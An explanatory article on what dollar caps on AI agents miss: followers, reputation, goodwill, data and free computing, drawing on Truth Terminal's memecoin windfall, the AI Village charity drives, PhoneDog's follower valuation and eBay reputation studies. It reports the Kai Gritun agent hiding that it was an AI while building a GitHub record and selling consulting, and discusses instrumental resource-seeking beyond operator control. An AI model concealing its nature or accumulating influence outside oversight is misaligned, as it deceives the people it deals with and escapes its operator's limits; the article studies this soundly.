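# Resources an AI agent can gather without spending money, and whether they can be limited

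## What does a dollar cap on an AI agent count, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It may browse the web, post on a forum, write code or pay for something. Mercury's *Agent cards*, a help page for businesses that give agents payment cards, lists buying office supplies, booking flights and managing online advertising as typical jobs. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, sets its limits and usually owns its accounts. Because an agent can spend money quickly, and while its operator is asleep, many operators set a dollar cap, which is a limit on how much the agent may spend in a single run or in a period such as a month.

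A dollar cap limits what an agent spends. It doesn't count useful things the agent gets without buying them, such as followers, a good reputation, or computing time that a provider gives away. Some of these later turn into money, access or influence over people's decisions. An operator who wants to limit an agent's resources as well as its spending needs to know that the cap limits only the spending.

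### How a cap works

Software enforces a dollar cap by adding each charge to a running total as the agent incurs it. Once the total reaches the cap, the software stops the agent or sends its next purchase to a person for approval.

*Budget*, the software company Docker's documentation for its agent tool, shows this on a small scale. The operator sets a maximum cost, say 50 cents, in a settings file. The tool prices each response from the AI model by its tokens (the word fragments AI developers use to meter text) and adds the price to the session's total. It checks the total between turns and, if the agent has gone over, ends the run with a message naming the limit. Docker's sample message reports $0.0312 used of $0.0300. Because the tool checks only between turns, a run can exceed the limit by as much as the turn in progress costs, so Docker advises operators to leave some headroom.

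A dollar cap shared by several agents can fail if each agent counts only its own spending. Engineers at Microsoft found this problem while building TokenOps, a system that controls the cost of an agent's run. Their test bench had two agents, one to search and one to summarise, under a single cap of $2. Each agent had its own counter starting at zero, so the pair could spend $4 while every check passed. The engineers fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both agents read and write. Docker similarly makes all the helpers that an agent starts share one budget, since otherwise an agent could multiply its budget by delegating work.

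Some caps also take effect late. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, which covers agents on the company's data platform, warns that an agent may be over its monthly budget for up to eight hours before the platform responds.

A business can check an agent's purchases before any money moves. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards that a business gives to an agent, with a limit per purchase, a limit per month, or both. When the agent tries to buy something, the business receives a request with the amount and the merchant's name. By default, the business's software has two seconds to approve or decline the request before the card's standing rules apply, and it can send a doubtful charge to a human reviewer. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a person reviews every request before the agent receives the means to pay.

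The agent cannot lift these limits itself. Mercury allows only a human to create an agent card or raise the card's limit, and the human must do so in Mercury's app. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, has the same rule for spending limits on its agent wallet.

Dollar caps do seem to limit spending. In 27 trials by Microsoft, which made TokenOps, the system cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. The test was small, and TokenOps also steers runs toward cheaper models before it stops them, so the cap alone does not account for all of the improvement. Still, software can clearly hold an agent to a sum of money.

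### What goes into the total

Products differ a good deal in which costs they count toward a dollar cap. Lens's *Spending Controls*, for a platform on which businesses run agents, counts only model costs, which cover input tokens, output tokens, and tokens the provider stores for reuse. It leaves out infrastructure costs and the platform's hourly charge for running the agent. An agent under Lens's sample limit of $100 a month can therefore cost its operator more than that.

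A Stripe card's limit, by contrast, covers purchases made with the card. It counts the cost of running the model only if the agent pays that bill with the card. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, caps how much USDC and its euro counterpart an agent can move through a Circle wallet. The default limit is 100 USDC a month. An operator who wants one figure for all of an agent's spending has to combine several of these limits.

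Docker's documentation also covers models that operators run on their own machines, which have no list price. Their responses add nothing to the total because, as Docker puts it, "there is no honest number to add". The tool marks the reading as incomplete and lets the operator enter a price by hand. Such a price, based on what something similar costs and assigned to something nobody bought, is an *imputed price*.

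An operator can close most of these gaps by setting both a model limit and a card limit, and by entering a price for the local model by hand. Even if the total then includes every bill the agent runs up, it still leaves out anything that never produces a bill.

### Six resources that appear on no bill

The resources that a dollar cap leaves out include six that an agent can gather without spending money. *Followers* are people who have chosen to receive what the agent publishes. *Reputation* is what others expect of the agent because of its record. *Goodwill* is people's readiness to help or favor the agent without pay. A plumber who does excellent work but insults his customers has a good reputation for his work but no goodwill. *Data* is information that the agent has collected and can use again. *Volunteer help* is work that people do for the agent without pay. *Free computing* comes mostly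 from free tiers, the amount of an online service that a provider gives each account without charge.

Free computing is the easiest of the six to price. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each customer organisation 1,550 free hours a month of code execution (running programs on Anthropic's machines) and charges 5 cents an hour after that, according to its *Pricing*. At that rate the free hours would cost $77.50 a month, but a cap based on the operator's Anthropic bill counts them as $0.

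Some things that benefit an agent are not resources, so calling all six "resources" needs some defence. Three tests seem reasonable. First, a resource must last or renew. A free tier that refills each month passes, but a joke that ten thousand people laugh at and forget does not. Second, the agent must be able to direct it, meaning that the agent's own actions decide when it is used and for what. A mailing list that the operator keeps locked away fails this test. Legal ownership matters less. The operator usually owns the accounts, but an agent that can use them to write to 8,000 people has that resource regardless. Third, a resource must serve many purposes. A voucher that can only be spent on tulip bulbs fails this test, even though it lasts and the agent can direct it.

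The six resources don't all pass these tests equally well. Free computing does well on all three. Goodwill may not pass the test of direction, since the people who feel it choose when to act on it, and volunteers can always say no. Reputation may not pass the test of breadth, since an agent known for good advice about tomatoes may find that this doesn't help it much outside the forum where it gave the advice. Followers seem to do best on the tests when the agent can reach them whenever it chooses. In a well-known case, Truth Terminal, an X account with an AI model behind it, gained a following that turned into money.

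### An invented example

The following example and its results are invented. An operator tells an agent to "grow a gardening newsletter" and gives it $100 a month for three months. The budget is ordinary, equal to Lens's sample limit and close to Circle's default.

At the end of the three months the agent's ledger shows $300 spent. Every charge is there and the agent never went over. The agent also now has:

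- 8,000 subscribers
- a record of 40 accepted contributions on a gardening forum
- 12 volunteer moderators, who keep order in the newsletter's comment pages
- a contact list of growers, seed sellers and local clubs
- several free-tier accounts with online services

These are stocks, amounts the agent holds at a given moment, whereas the $100 a month is a flow, an amount spent over a period. Even the inventory leaves out goodwill. Presumably some of the people whose questions the agent answered on the forum would do it a favor if it asked, but nobody can look up how many.

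The operator may be delighted with all this, having asked for subscribers. But the ledger would look exactly the same if the agent had 80 subscribers and a ban from the forum, so it doesn't help anyone judge what the agent can now do.

### Why more options can help an agent

One argument says that agents will tend to gather such things whatever their goals. It starts from a piece of elementary mathematics. Let an agent choose the best action from a set A, where u(a) is how well action a serves its goal. Now add some options, so that the agent chooses from a larger set B that contains all of A. Then

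max of u over B ≥ max of u over A

for any goal u, because everything in A is still available. Formal measures of an agent's power build on comparisons of this kind.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a stronger claim, which it calls the resource constraint thesis. It argues that an AI agent will need assets such as money, energy and above all computing power, whatever its goal, because it cannot run without computing power. The thesis builds on the older idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate things useful.

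This is plausible for electricity but much less obvious for a following among gardeners. The inequality above is weak, because for many goals the extra option is never the best and the agent gains nothing by having it. The inequality also assumes that the agent can ignore an option without losing anything, and that other people behave the same way whether or not the agent has it. A following can make both assumptions false. Subscribers expect replies to their messages, which use tokens, and a large account may attract the attention of a platform's staff when a small one would not.

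The task matters too. An agent told to "grow a newsletter" can use this month's larger audience to grow further next month, because the task has no end point. An agent told to "book a table for four on Friday" has no use for 8,000 subscribers. So the claim that added options help an agent should carry three conditions. The goal must be open-ended, or take long enough to pursue that the agent can use what it gathers. The resource must be worth the effort of getting and keeping it, and the operator's rules must leave the agent free to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources or freedom of action could become useful to a system as means, depending on the system and its constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

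The newsletter example doesn't depend on how this question is settled. The agent gained a reputation and a staff of moderators by doing what its operator asked, and it would have them even if it had never planned to acquire them or considered how it might use them later.

### Doesn't the cap limit everything anyway?

A good objection to all of this is that the cap already limits followers and goodwill indirectly, by limiting the effort that goes into getting them, so nothing else needs to be counted. An agent does nothing without running its model, and somebody usually pays for that. Every forum answer and every welcome note to a new moderator uses tokens. Using the resources later takes tokens too, since 8,000 subscribers are of no use to an agent that cannot afford to write to them.

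The first half of this is right. Microsoft gives the cost of a run as a sum over all its model calls:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

If each action costs at least c dollars and the cap is K dollars, the agent can take at most K/c actions. We don't yet know how high that limit is.

Suppose the newsletter agent pays $20 a month to a mailing service and has $80 left for its model. To write a forum post, it reads 3,000 tokens (its instructions and the thread it is answering) and writes 500 (a few hundred words). At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the reading costs 0.6 cents and the writing 0.5 cents. Each post therefore costs 1.1 cents, so $80 buys about 7,300 posts a month, or 240 a day.

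Anthropic currently charges those prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. Both companies also sell a small model at a twentieth of the price, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as Sol.

One fair defense of the objection is that real posts cost more than this. An agent that works through a web browser has to send the model about 6,600 extra tokens with each request to describe the browser's controls, and an average web page adds about 2,500. A web search costs a cent. Some platforms also charge for posts made by software. X charges 1.5 cents for a plain post and 20 cents for one with a link, and most of a newsletter's posts will need a link. The table estimates the cost in each case, using a guess of ten steps for a post made through a browser.

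| What one post involves | Cost per post | Posts for $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only, small model ($0.10 and $0.50 per million) | 0.055 cents | 145,000 |
| Tokens only, mid-range model ($2 and $10) | 1.1 cents | 7,300 |
| Mid-range model and one web search | 2.1 cents | 3,800 |
| Mid-range model and X's fee for a plain post | 2.6 cents | 3,100 |
| Tokens only, GPT-6 Astra ($10 and $50) | 5.5 cents | 1,450 |
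| Mid-range model and X's fee for a post with a link | 21.1 cents | 380 |
| Mid-range model, ten browser steps | 29 cents | 270 |

The web-search row leaves out the tokens in the search results, and the browser row leaves out screenshots, both of which would raise the cost. The browser row also leaves out Anthropic's large discount on input it has already stored, which would lower the cost. X's fee tightens a cap only if the cap counts that fee, and a model-cost cap like Lens's does not.

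This partly supports the objection. The number of posts falls by a factor of more than 500 from the cheapest row to the most expensive, and an operator who knows only that the cap is $80 can't tell which row applies. But even 270 posts a month is nine a day, and a person who wrote nine considered answers a day on a gardening forum would be one of its main contributors. At 240 posts a day, the forum's members would lose patience or its staff would close the account well before the money ran out.

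A fixed dollar cap also allows an agent to produce more when model prices fall. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). For an agent on that model, the number of these posts that $80 could buy rose from about 13,000 to about 67,000 without any operator changing a cap.

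A dollar cap loosely limits how many attempts the agent makes, but not how many followers each attempt brings in, which has no connection with the price of tokens. At 7,300 posts a month, the invented agent would have needed about one new subscriber for every three posts to reach 8,000 in three months. One answer that a popular gardening writer passes on might bring in 2,000 subscribers for 1.1 cents, while several hundred others might bring in none at 1.1 cents each. The 12 moderators also do work for the newsletter that uses none of the agent's tokens. Microsoft concedes a similar limit in its own system, which can stop a run for spending too much but cannot determine whether the spending produced a correct answer.

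The gap widens over time. On the first day of a fourth month, the spending total resets to zero and the agent has a fresh $100, but it keeps its 8,000 subscribers. It can do far more with that $100 than it could in the first month, because a single message now reaches all of them.

If the operator set a very low cap, such as $1 a month for the model, the agent could afford about 90 short posts and would presumably gather much less. But the posts that bring in subscribers and build a reputation are the ones the operator is paying for, so a cap low enough to prevent that accumulation would also end the newsletter.

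## When does a social-media following turn into money?

The hypothetical newsletter agent finished its third month with 8,000 subscribers and no income. Subscribers bring in money only when somebody decides to pay, which can happen in about five ways. Followers can give money or buy a subscription. A company can pay for a sponsored post. The platform can pay accounts that draw a lot of attention. Or the account can recommend something it already owns, so that followers who buy it push up the price.

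The table gives the usual arrangements, though terms differ between platforms and countries.

| Route | Who pays | How soon | What it takes to receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Followers and admirers | Sometimes within a day of asking | A fundraising page, a payment account or a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Subscriptions | Readers, usually every month | Weeks or months, as free readers decide to pay | An account with a payment company, which checks the identity of the person or business behind it |
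| Sponsored posts | An advertiser | After a negotiation, and often after the post appears | Someone who can sign a contract and declare the income |
| Platform payments | The platform | Once the account qualifies, then on the platform's schedule | An account in good standing and a payee whom the platform can identify |
| Endorsing an asset | People who buy the asset later | Days, sometimes hours | Some of the asset, and a buyer for it |

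An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. The money therefore normally goes to the operator or another person or organisation. Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by a company that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, points out that software can hold tokens without passing the identity checks that banks require.

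Whether a dollar cap still limits the agent's spending depends on where the money goes. If a reader's $5 goes to the operator's bank account, the agent can spend no more than before, but if it goes into a wallet the agent can use, the cap may not cover it. Circle's limit, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from spending another token from a different wallet.

Even a small share of readers could pay enough to exceed the newsletter's budget. If one subscriber in a hundred paid $5 a month, which is a guess, the newsletter would take in $400 a month, four times what the agent spends.

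An agent can also ask for gifts without an audience, but this seems to work badly. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents on a network called iLands sent to Futurism, a technology news site, over six weeks. Many offered to write articles for a fee. One agent, named Yun, was trying to earn its first $20 and reported that its listing had drawn no orders in 26 days. Such emails are weak evidence of an agent's earnings, because a sender asking for money has a reason to appear poor. Still, it seems plausible that strangers don't pay an agent they have never heard of.

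### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal had an audience, and it received far more than $20. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created it by training a version of Meta's Llama model partly on long conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude. Those conversations had produced a mock religion based on a crude internet meme from the 1990s. Ayrey gave the model an X account on 17 June 2024, according to *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline by the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks. It posted jokes, philosophy and claims to be sentient.

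The account had only a few dozen followers at first, The Information reports. Then Marc Andreessen, a well-known venture capitalist, followed it and began to chat with it in public. When he offered a grant, the bot replied with a list of things it could use. According to the Daily Dot, the list included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. On 9 July, three weeks after the account opened, Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth roughly $50,000.

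The bot received that $50,000 because one of the few people watching happened to be very rich and found it funny, not because its following was large. The payment works out to more than $1,000 for each of its few dozen followers, but an operator can't use that average to predict what the next few dozen would bring in.

The second round of money came from people who hadn't heard of the project in July. On 10 October somebody launched a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a cryptocurrency. GOAT is a memecoin, a token that people trade because of a joke, with no business or income behind it. Neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal created it, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. But the joke came from Truth Terminal's posts, and it promoted the token to its followers on X.

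Within about a week, GOAT had a market value of just under $300 million. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that it was over $800 million less than two weeks after the launch. Market value here means the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which is much more than anyone could get by selling them all.

Truth Terminal could profit from promoting GOAT only because it owned some. Another X user had prompted the bot to set up a wallet, and people had sent tokens to it. By 15 October the wallet held about $656,000 of tokens, including 1.93 million GOAT that Arkham valued at about $635,000. That was about 0.2% of the one billion GOAT in existence.

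The next table shows what those 1.93 million tokens would have been worth later if the wallet had kept them. It combines Arkham's count with prices from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*, and a December 2024 market value from Fortune (2024).

| Date | Market value of all GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $329 million | $635,000 |
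| 17 November 2024 (the peak) | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million |
| 19 December 2024 | $510 million | $980,000 |
| April 2026 | $19 million | $36,000 |
| August 2026 | $14 million | $27,000 |

Anyone who bought at the peak and held until August 2026 lost about 99% of their money. When a following is turned into money this way, the money comes from later buyers, many of whom were presumably part of the audience.

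GOAT was only part of what people sent. Strangers put more than 300 different tokens, most of them worthless, into the famous wallet so that anyone who looked it up would see the tokens' names. Blockworks calls this cheap advertising. The gifts were close to sponsorship, since the senders hoped for an endorsement.

In one case, fans searching the old Claude conversations found an outline for a coin called SCOOP, in which one character was to hold half the supply. They created the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day. Selling it would not have raised either amount, because nobody can sell half of a coin's supply at the going price.

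The same caution applies to the larger totals. Index.vn valued the wallet at about $40 million six months after Andreessen's grant. The GOAT tokens that Arkham counted were never worth more than $2.6 million, so most of the $40 million must have come from other tokens or later gifts.

It is unclear how much of this Truth Terminal's following caused. The account had about 113,000 followers in late October 2024. "Memecoins turn attention into money," as Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* puts it, and people bought GOAT partly because the account was so good at getting attention. But Andreessen's name and press coverage also helped, and memecoins in general were rising that month. Solana, the network GOAT uses, has millions of memecoins, and hardly anybody writes about the ones that failed. So this case shows that an audience can turn into a large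 sum within days, but not how often that happens.

### What the human creator controlled

Andy Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared, according to Blockworks. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explains that he chooses among the branches a conversation could take. Protos adds that he could modify the code or shut Truth Terminal down. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, is therefore wrong, or at least badly overstated, when it describes Truth Terminal as running its account "without human involvement".

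The Information, however, reports that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. Both accounts can be true, because the model may well have written the endorsement on its own and a person then allowed it to be posted.

Ayrey's control over the money was firmer. When Andreessen asked where to send the grant, the model invented a bitcoin address, and the money would have been lost if he had sent it there. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post, according to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article on the Argentine news site MDZ. In October 2024 the bot still couldn't sign transactions, so it couldn't spend or sell anything in its wallet. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that the legal duties that come with promoting an investment fall on Ayrey too.

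Since early 2025, a foundation that Ayrey set up has held the wallets and the intellectual property. Coinlive quotes him describing it as short-term "guardianship" or "custody", with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal independent. Ayrey also arranged a private sale of the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another memecoin. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey required the tokens to be "held responsibly". This sale, which a person carried out, turned the tokens into usable funds.

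As of June 2026, MDZ's article described an AI that had earned $66 million and could not spend any of it. The $66 million figure is somewhat doubtful, given what had happened to GOAT by then, but the claim that the AI could not spend the money fits everything else on record. Truth Terminal's posts attracted the money, but people received it, kept it and decided when to sell. An operator worried about what an agent could do with a following should therefore check who can sign the wallet's transactions.

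### Two charity drives

The AI Village is a more ordinary case. Its agents had much more freedom but raised much less money. This public project gives several AI models a computer each, sets them a shared goal and streams what they do. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice. The agents ran for about two hours a day for 30 days, and at that time the public could talk to them in the project's chat.

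In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of what worked. It set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving, opened a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers, sent out a press release and held a public question-and-answer session. It also tried to thank the donors by email, using an address it had made up. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, or about $33 for each hour they ran.

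In 2026 the organisers repeated the exercise with newer models and a similar number of hours. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, all more impressive than the previous year's work, and raised $510. GPT-5.4, which ran the X account this time, ended up with barely ten followers.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to people's lack of interest. Most of the money in 2025 had come from people who were watching the agents, and fewer people cared to watch in 2026. The organisers had closed the chat to humans, so nobody could encourage or help the agents. A fundraiser run by AI was also less novel by then, since many people were using agents at work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, on sites built for agents.

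The two drives cannot show whether better models raise less money, as Tekofsky acknowledges. The rules of the chat, the public mood and the agents' audience changed along with the models. A Claude model ran the social media account in the first year and a GPT model in the second, and Tekofsky thinks the Claude Sonnet models are better at it. The second drive also lacked the novelty of the first. To separate these causes, the organisers would have to run old and new models side by side under the same rules, several times.

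The two drives don't show that followers bring in donations either. The 2025 drive raised $1,984 with hundreds of followers, which is less than $10 per follower if there were at least 200. The 2026 drive raised $510 with ten followers, or $51 per follower. More likely, most donors were watching the stream and never came through Twitter. In both years JustGiving or a similar page could pass the money to the charity, so the agents didn't need to hold any of it.

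### Influencers who don't exist

People also run social media accounts for AI-generated characters. These accounts provide some evidence about audiences, but little about what an agent could do alone, because a person makes the decisions.

*No one actually likes AI influencers* (Broderick, 2026) describes an AI influencer called Juanito Bravo, a lifelike Latin American version of the cartoon character Johnny Bravo. His TikTok account opened at the start of October 2026. By the middle of the month it had around 60,000 followers, and its most popular video had 20 million views. Many of the early comments asked whether he was AI, but that doubt evidently didn't keep people from following him.

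Several accounts on X announced that Juanito Bravo had made $13,700 from a single clip. Broderick found no basis for the number and thinks somebody made it up. One of the X users admitted, in a post he later deleted, that he had written about Juanito Bravo only to earn money from X's rewards program, which pays users for posts that do well. Claims about influencers' earnings usually come from people who profit when others believe them, so without a payment record they are very weak evidence.

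Popularity can also cost money. Broderick describes *Teach My Little Sister How To Drive*, a computer game with a character that runs on Google's Gemini model. The free demo became a hit, and the developers now pay $1,000 a day for the tokens it uses. An agent that answers every follower's message also has higher token costs as its following grows, though on a smaller scale.

### What is one follower worth?

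An operator who wanted to include followers in a budget would need a price for them. The company PhoneDog once proposed such a price in court.

PhoneDog reviews mobile phones. Its employee Noah Kravitz tweeted for the company as @PhoneDog_Noah and built up about 17,000 followers. When he resigned he changed the name on the account to @noahkravitz and kept using it. The company sued him in 2011, arguing that the followers were like a customer list and belonged to PhoneDog. The Digital Media Law Project sets out how the company arrived at its damages. It took a value of $2.50 per follower per month, which it said was the industry standard, and multiplied:

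17,000 followers × $2.50 = $42,500 a month

$42,500 × 8 months = $340,000

Fortune's *Who owns your Twitter followers, you or your employer?* (2012) gives the period as 18 months, but that would make the claim $765,000. Insurance Journal (2012) confirms the eight months and reports that the two sides settled in December 2012 on undisclosed terms, with Kravitz keeping the account, which by then had more than 23,000 followers. No court decided whether $2.50 was right. Snyder (2012), writing on a legal blog, concludes that the question of what a Twitter follower is worth "remains unanswered".

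The gardening newsletter's 8,000 subscribers would be worth $20,000 a month at PhoneDog's rate. They would bring in $400 under the earlier guess that one in a hundred pays $5. The first estimate is fifty times the second, and neither is obviously absurd.

PhoneDog's figure isn't a market price, because PhoneDog chose it as the party that stood to collect the damages, and nobody had offered to buy the account at that rate. PhoneDog also valued all followers equally, when a few may account for nearly all the money, as Andreessen did for Truth Terminal. It assumed that followers would have kept bringing in $2.50 each after Kravitz left, but they may have followed the account because they liked him, in which case a new employee with the same login would have inherited much less. The figure also leaves out the cost of writing the posts that keep followers interested.

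Per-follower values based on real holdings are hardly steadier. In October 2024, Truth Terminal's wallet was worth almost $6 per follower of the account. At August 2026 prices, the GOAT tokens in it are worth about 24 cents for each of those same followers. People buy and sell fake accounts at known prices, but those prices can't be used to estimate what a real reader might spend.

### How a following loses its value

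A platform can suddenly suspend or remove an account, which cuts the agent off from its followers there. During the 2025 charity drive, OpenAI's o1 model was trying to build up a record on Reddit so that it could post about the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. The newsletter agent is less vulnerable than most because it has its subscribers' email addresses and could write to them through another mailing service.

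Loss of interest is harder to see, because the follower count may hardly move. People who are bored with an account often scroll past its posts instead of unfollowing it. The GOAT token lost more than half its value in the month after its peak, but CoinMarketCap still lists nearly 76,000 holders. An operator who checks only the number of followers or holders would notice the decline late, if at all. Using an audience to make money may speed the decline, since followers who lost 99% on one recommendation are unlikely to act on the next.

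Finally, some followers aren't people. In the 2026 drive, Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a blogging site for AI agents that had 37 writers. Opus wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments, and there's no reason to think that any of the other 190 came from someone who could spend money.

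## Can an AI agent earn a reputation, and what does it buy?

An AI agent can earn a reputation wherever people judge strangers by what they have done, because a record lets people predict conduct. Most members of the gardening forum know nothing about the newsletter agent except that the forum has accepted 40 of its contributions. That record gives members some reason to expect the next one to be sound.

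Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes two things that people call reputation. One is a belief that somebody *is* something, such as competent. The other, which he prefers to call trust, is an expectation that somebody will *do* something, such as send the goods after taking the money.

Belief in competence grows by ordinary probability. Suppose half of a forum's new contributors are careful and answer correctly 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and answer correctly 60% of the time. If a newcomer's first ten answers are all correct, the probability that the newcomer is careful is

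0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.60¹⁰) ≈ 0.99

One wrong answer after that lowers it to about 93%. So a short record can be quite informative, provided the same person or system produced every answer.

### What a good record is worth

According to the standard explanation, a seller who could get away with cheating once would choose not to because they would lose the extra income that a good record brings. Competence doesn't explain this choice.

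Suppose a good record earns an extra π dollars a month, and a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, where δ is a little less than 1. Keeping the record is then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1−δ)

Cheating once is profitable only if it gains more than this. If π is $80 a month and δ is 0.99, the record is worth 0.99 × $80 / 0.01 = $7,920. A seller with that record would lose overall by cheating a customer out of $5,000, but would come out ahead at $10,000.

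Cabral's simplest model uses this reasoning. A seller gets a price of 1 for each product and spends e to make it properly, so an honest seller earns 1 − e each period. A seller who cheats saves e once, but then nobody buys. Putting π = 1 − e into the formula shows that honesty pays when e is no more than δ(1−e)/(1−δ), which simplifies to e ≤ δ.

The $7,920 depends heavily on δ, which must also reflect the chance that the seller won't still be there to collect the money. The table ignores ordinary discounting and varies only the chance of losing the account, keeping π at $80.

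| Chance of losing the account each month | δ | Value of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | $7,920 |
| 5% | 0.95 | $1,520 |
| 10% | 0.90 | $720 |
| 50% | 0.50 | $80 |

AI agents often operate for only a short time. If the operator plans to close the newsletter after three months, its reputation is worth nothing in the final month. Cabral shows that trust can fail from the start when everyone knows which sale will be the last and that the seller would cheat if it were profitable. Buyers expect cheating at the last sale, so the seller has no reputation to protect at the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first.

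The formula also assumes that whoever would lose the $80 a month makes the decision. With an AI agent, the agent makes the decision but the operator would lose the money. Whether the agent acts as if the loss mattered depends on its training and instructions, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Postcards on eBay

The best-known measurement of what a reputation is worth comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with co-author John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards there. His account had a score above 2,000, with only one negative rating.

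Swanson put together 200 pairs of closely matched lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. He gave buyers the same service from every account. To keep bidders from noticing the experiment, he gave each new account its own look and email address and put the two lots in a pair on sale in different weeks.

Buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more than the new ones, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about −1% to 19%). The established account also sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new ones. At the median price of $14.99, the premium is about $1.20 per lot, so a dealer who sold 66 such lots a month would earn the extra $80 in the example above.

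Some of that premium may come from bidders who remembered Swanson rather than from his public score. People who had already left feedback for him accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots. The new accounts received as many as 17 positive ratings during the experiment, with no measurable benefit.

A smaller experiment, with 35 pairs, found no measurable harm from one or two negative ratings on a new account either. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score and didn't open the comments. If so, an agent's record may earn money mainly where it is long and the site shows it as a number next to the price.

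### The record and the conduct can come apart

A name can also be sold, so customers may be relying on a previous owner's record. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, and customers who can't see when a name changes owners. In the model, firms trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The intuition is that if only good firms bought them, a good name would guarantee good work. Customers would pay a lot for that guarantee, so a bad firm would gain by buying a good name too.

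Filipovich (2000) found that, in several model economies, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse, even though the chance to sell an undamaged name at retirement might be expected to keep owners honest until then.

The contributor behind an AI agent's account can change without anyone selling the account. An operator can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or hand the login to another agent, and the forum will still display the same 40 accepted contributions. The new model may well be better than the old one, but the probability calculation above depends on the contributor staying the same, which forum members have no way to check.

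### Kai Gritun

On GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed, anyone can normally propose a change to a project's code by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept ("merge") it. Accepted pull requests are public, so they serve as a programmer's track record.

An account called Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories, as Apostol (2026) reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers did not know that an AI agent had written them and accepted several, including some in the programming tools Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn. The agent also discussed its code with reviewers and revised it.

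It then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, for which it accepted cryptocurrency, and cited its merged contributions as evidence of skill. In an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI assistant. The agent's GitHub profile and business website did not disclose that it was an AI.

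Lawson also works for Socket, the security company that publicised the case. Apostol doesn't name any customer who accepted the offer. She writes that the agent did all this without human intervention, but that is hard for an outsider to verify. The email's headers pointed to a Mac mini, a small home computer, but nobody can tell from them how often a person used it.

Most coding agents don't build a reputation of their own. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025 and found that maintainers merged about 81% of them. In the usual case, a developer asks an agent for a change, edits the result and merges it into a project the developer already works on. The agent is relying on the developer's standing, so the merge rate is weak evidence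 of how maintainers would treat an unknown agent.

Socket was concerned that somebody could later use such a record to attack software. The precedent is xz-utils, compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Somebody contributed to the project for about two years, gained the right to publish new versions, and in 2024 published versions with a hidden way into the computers that ran them.

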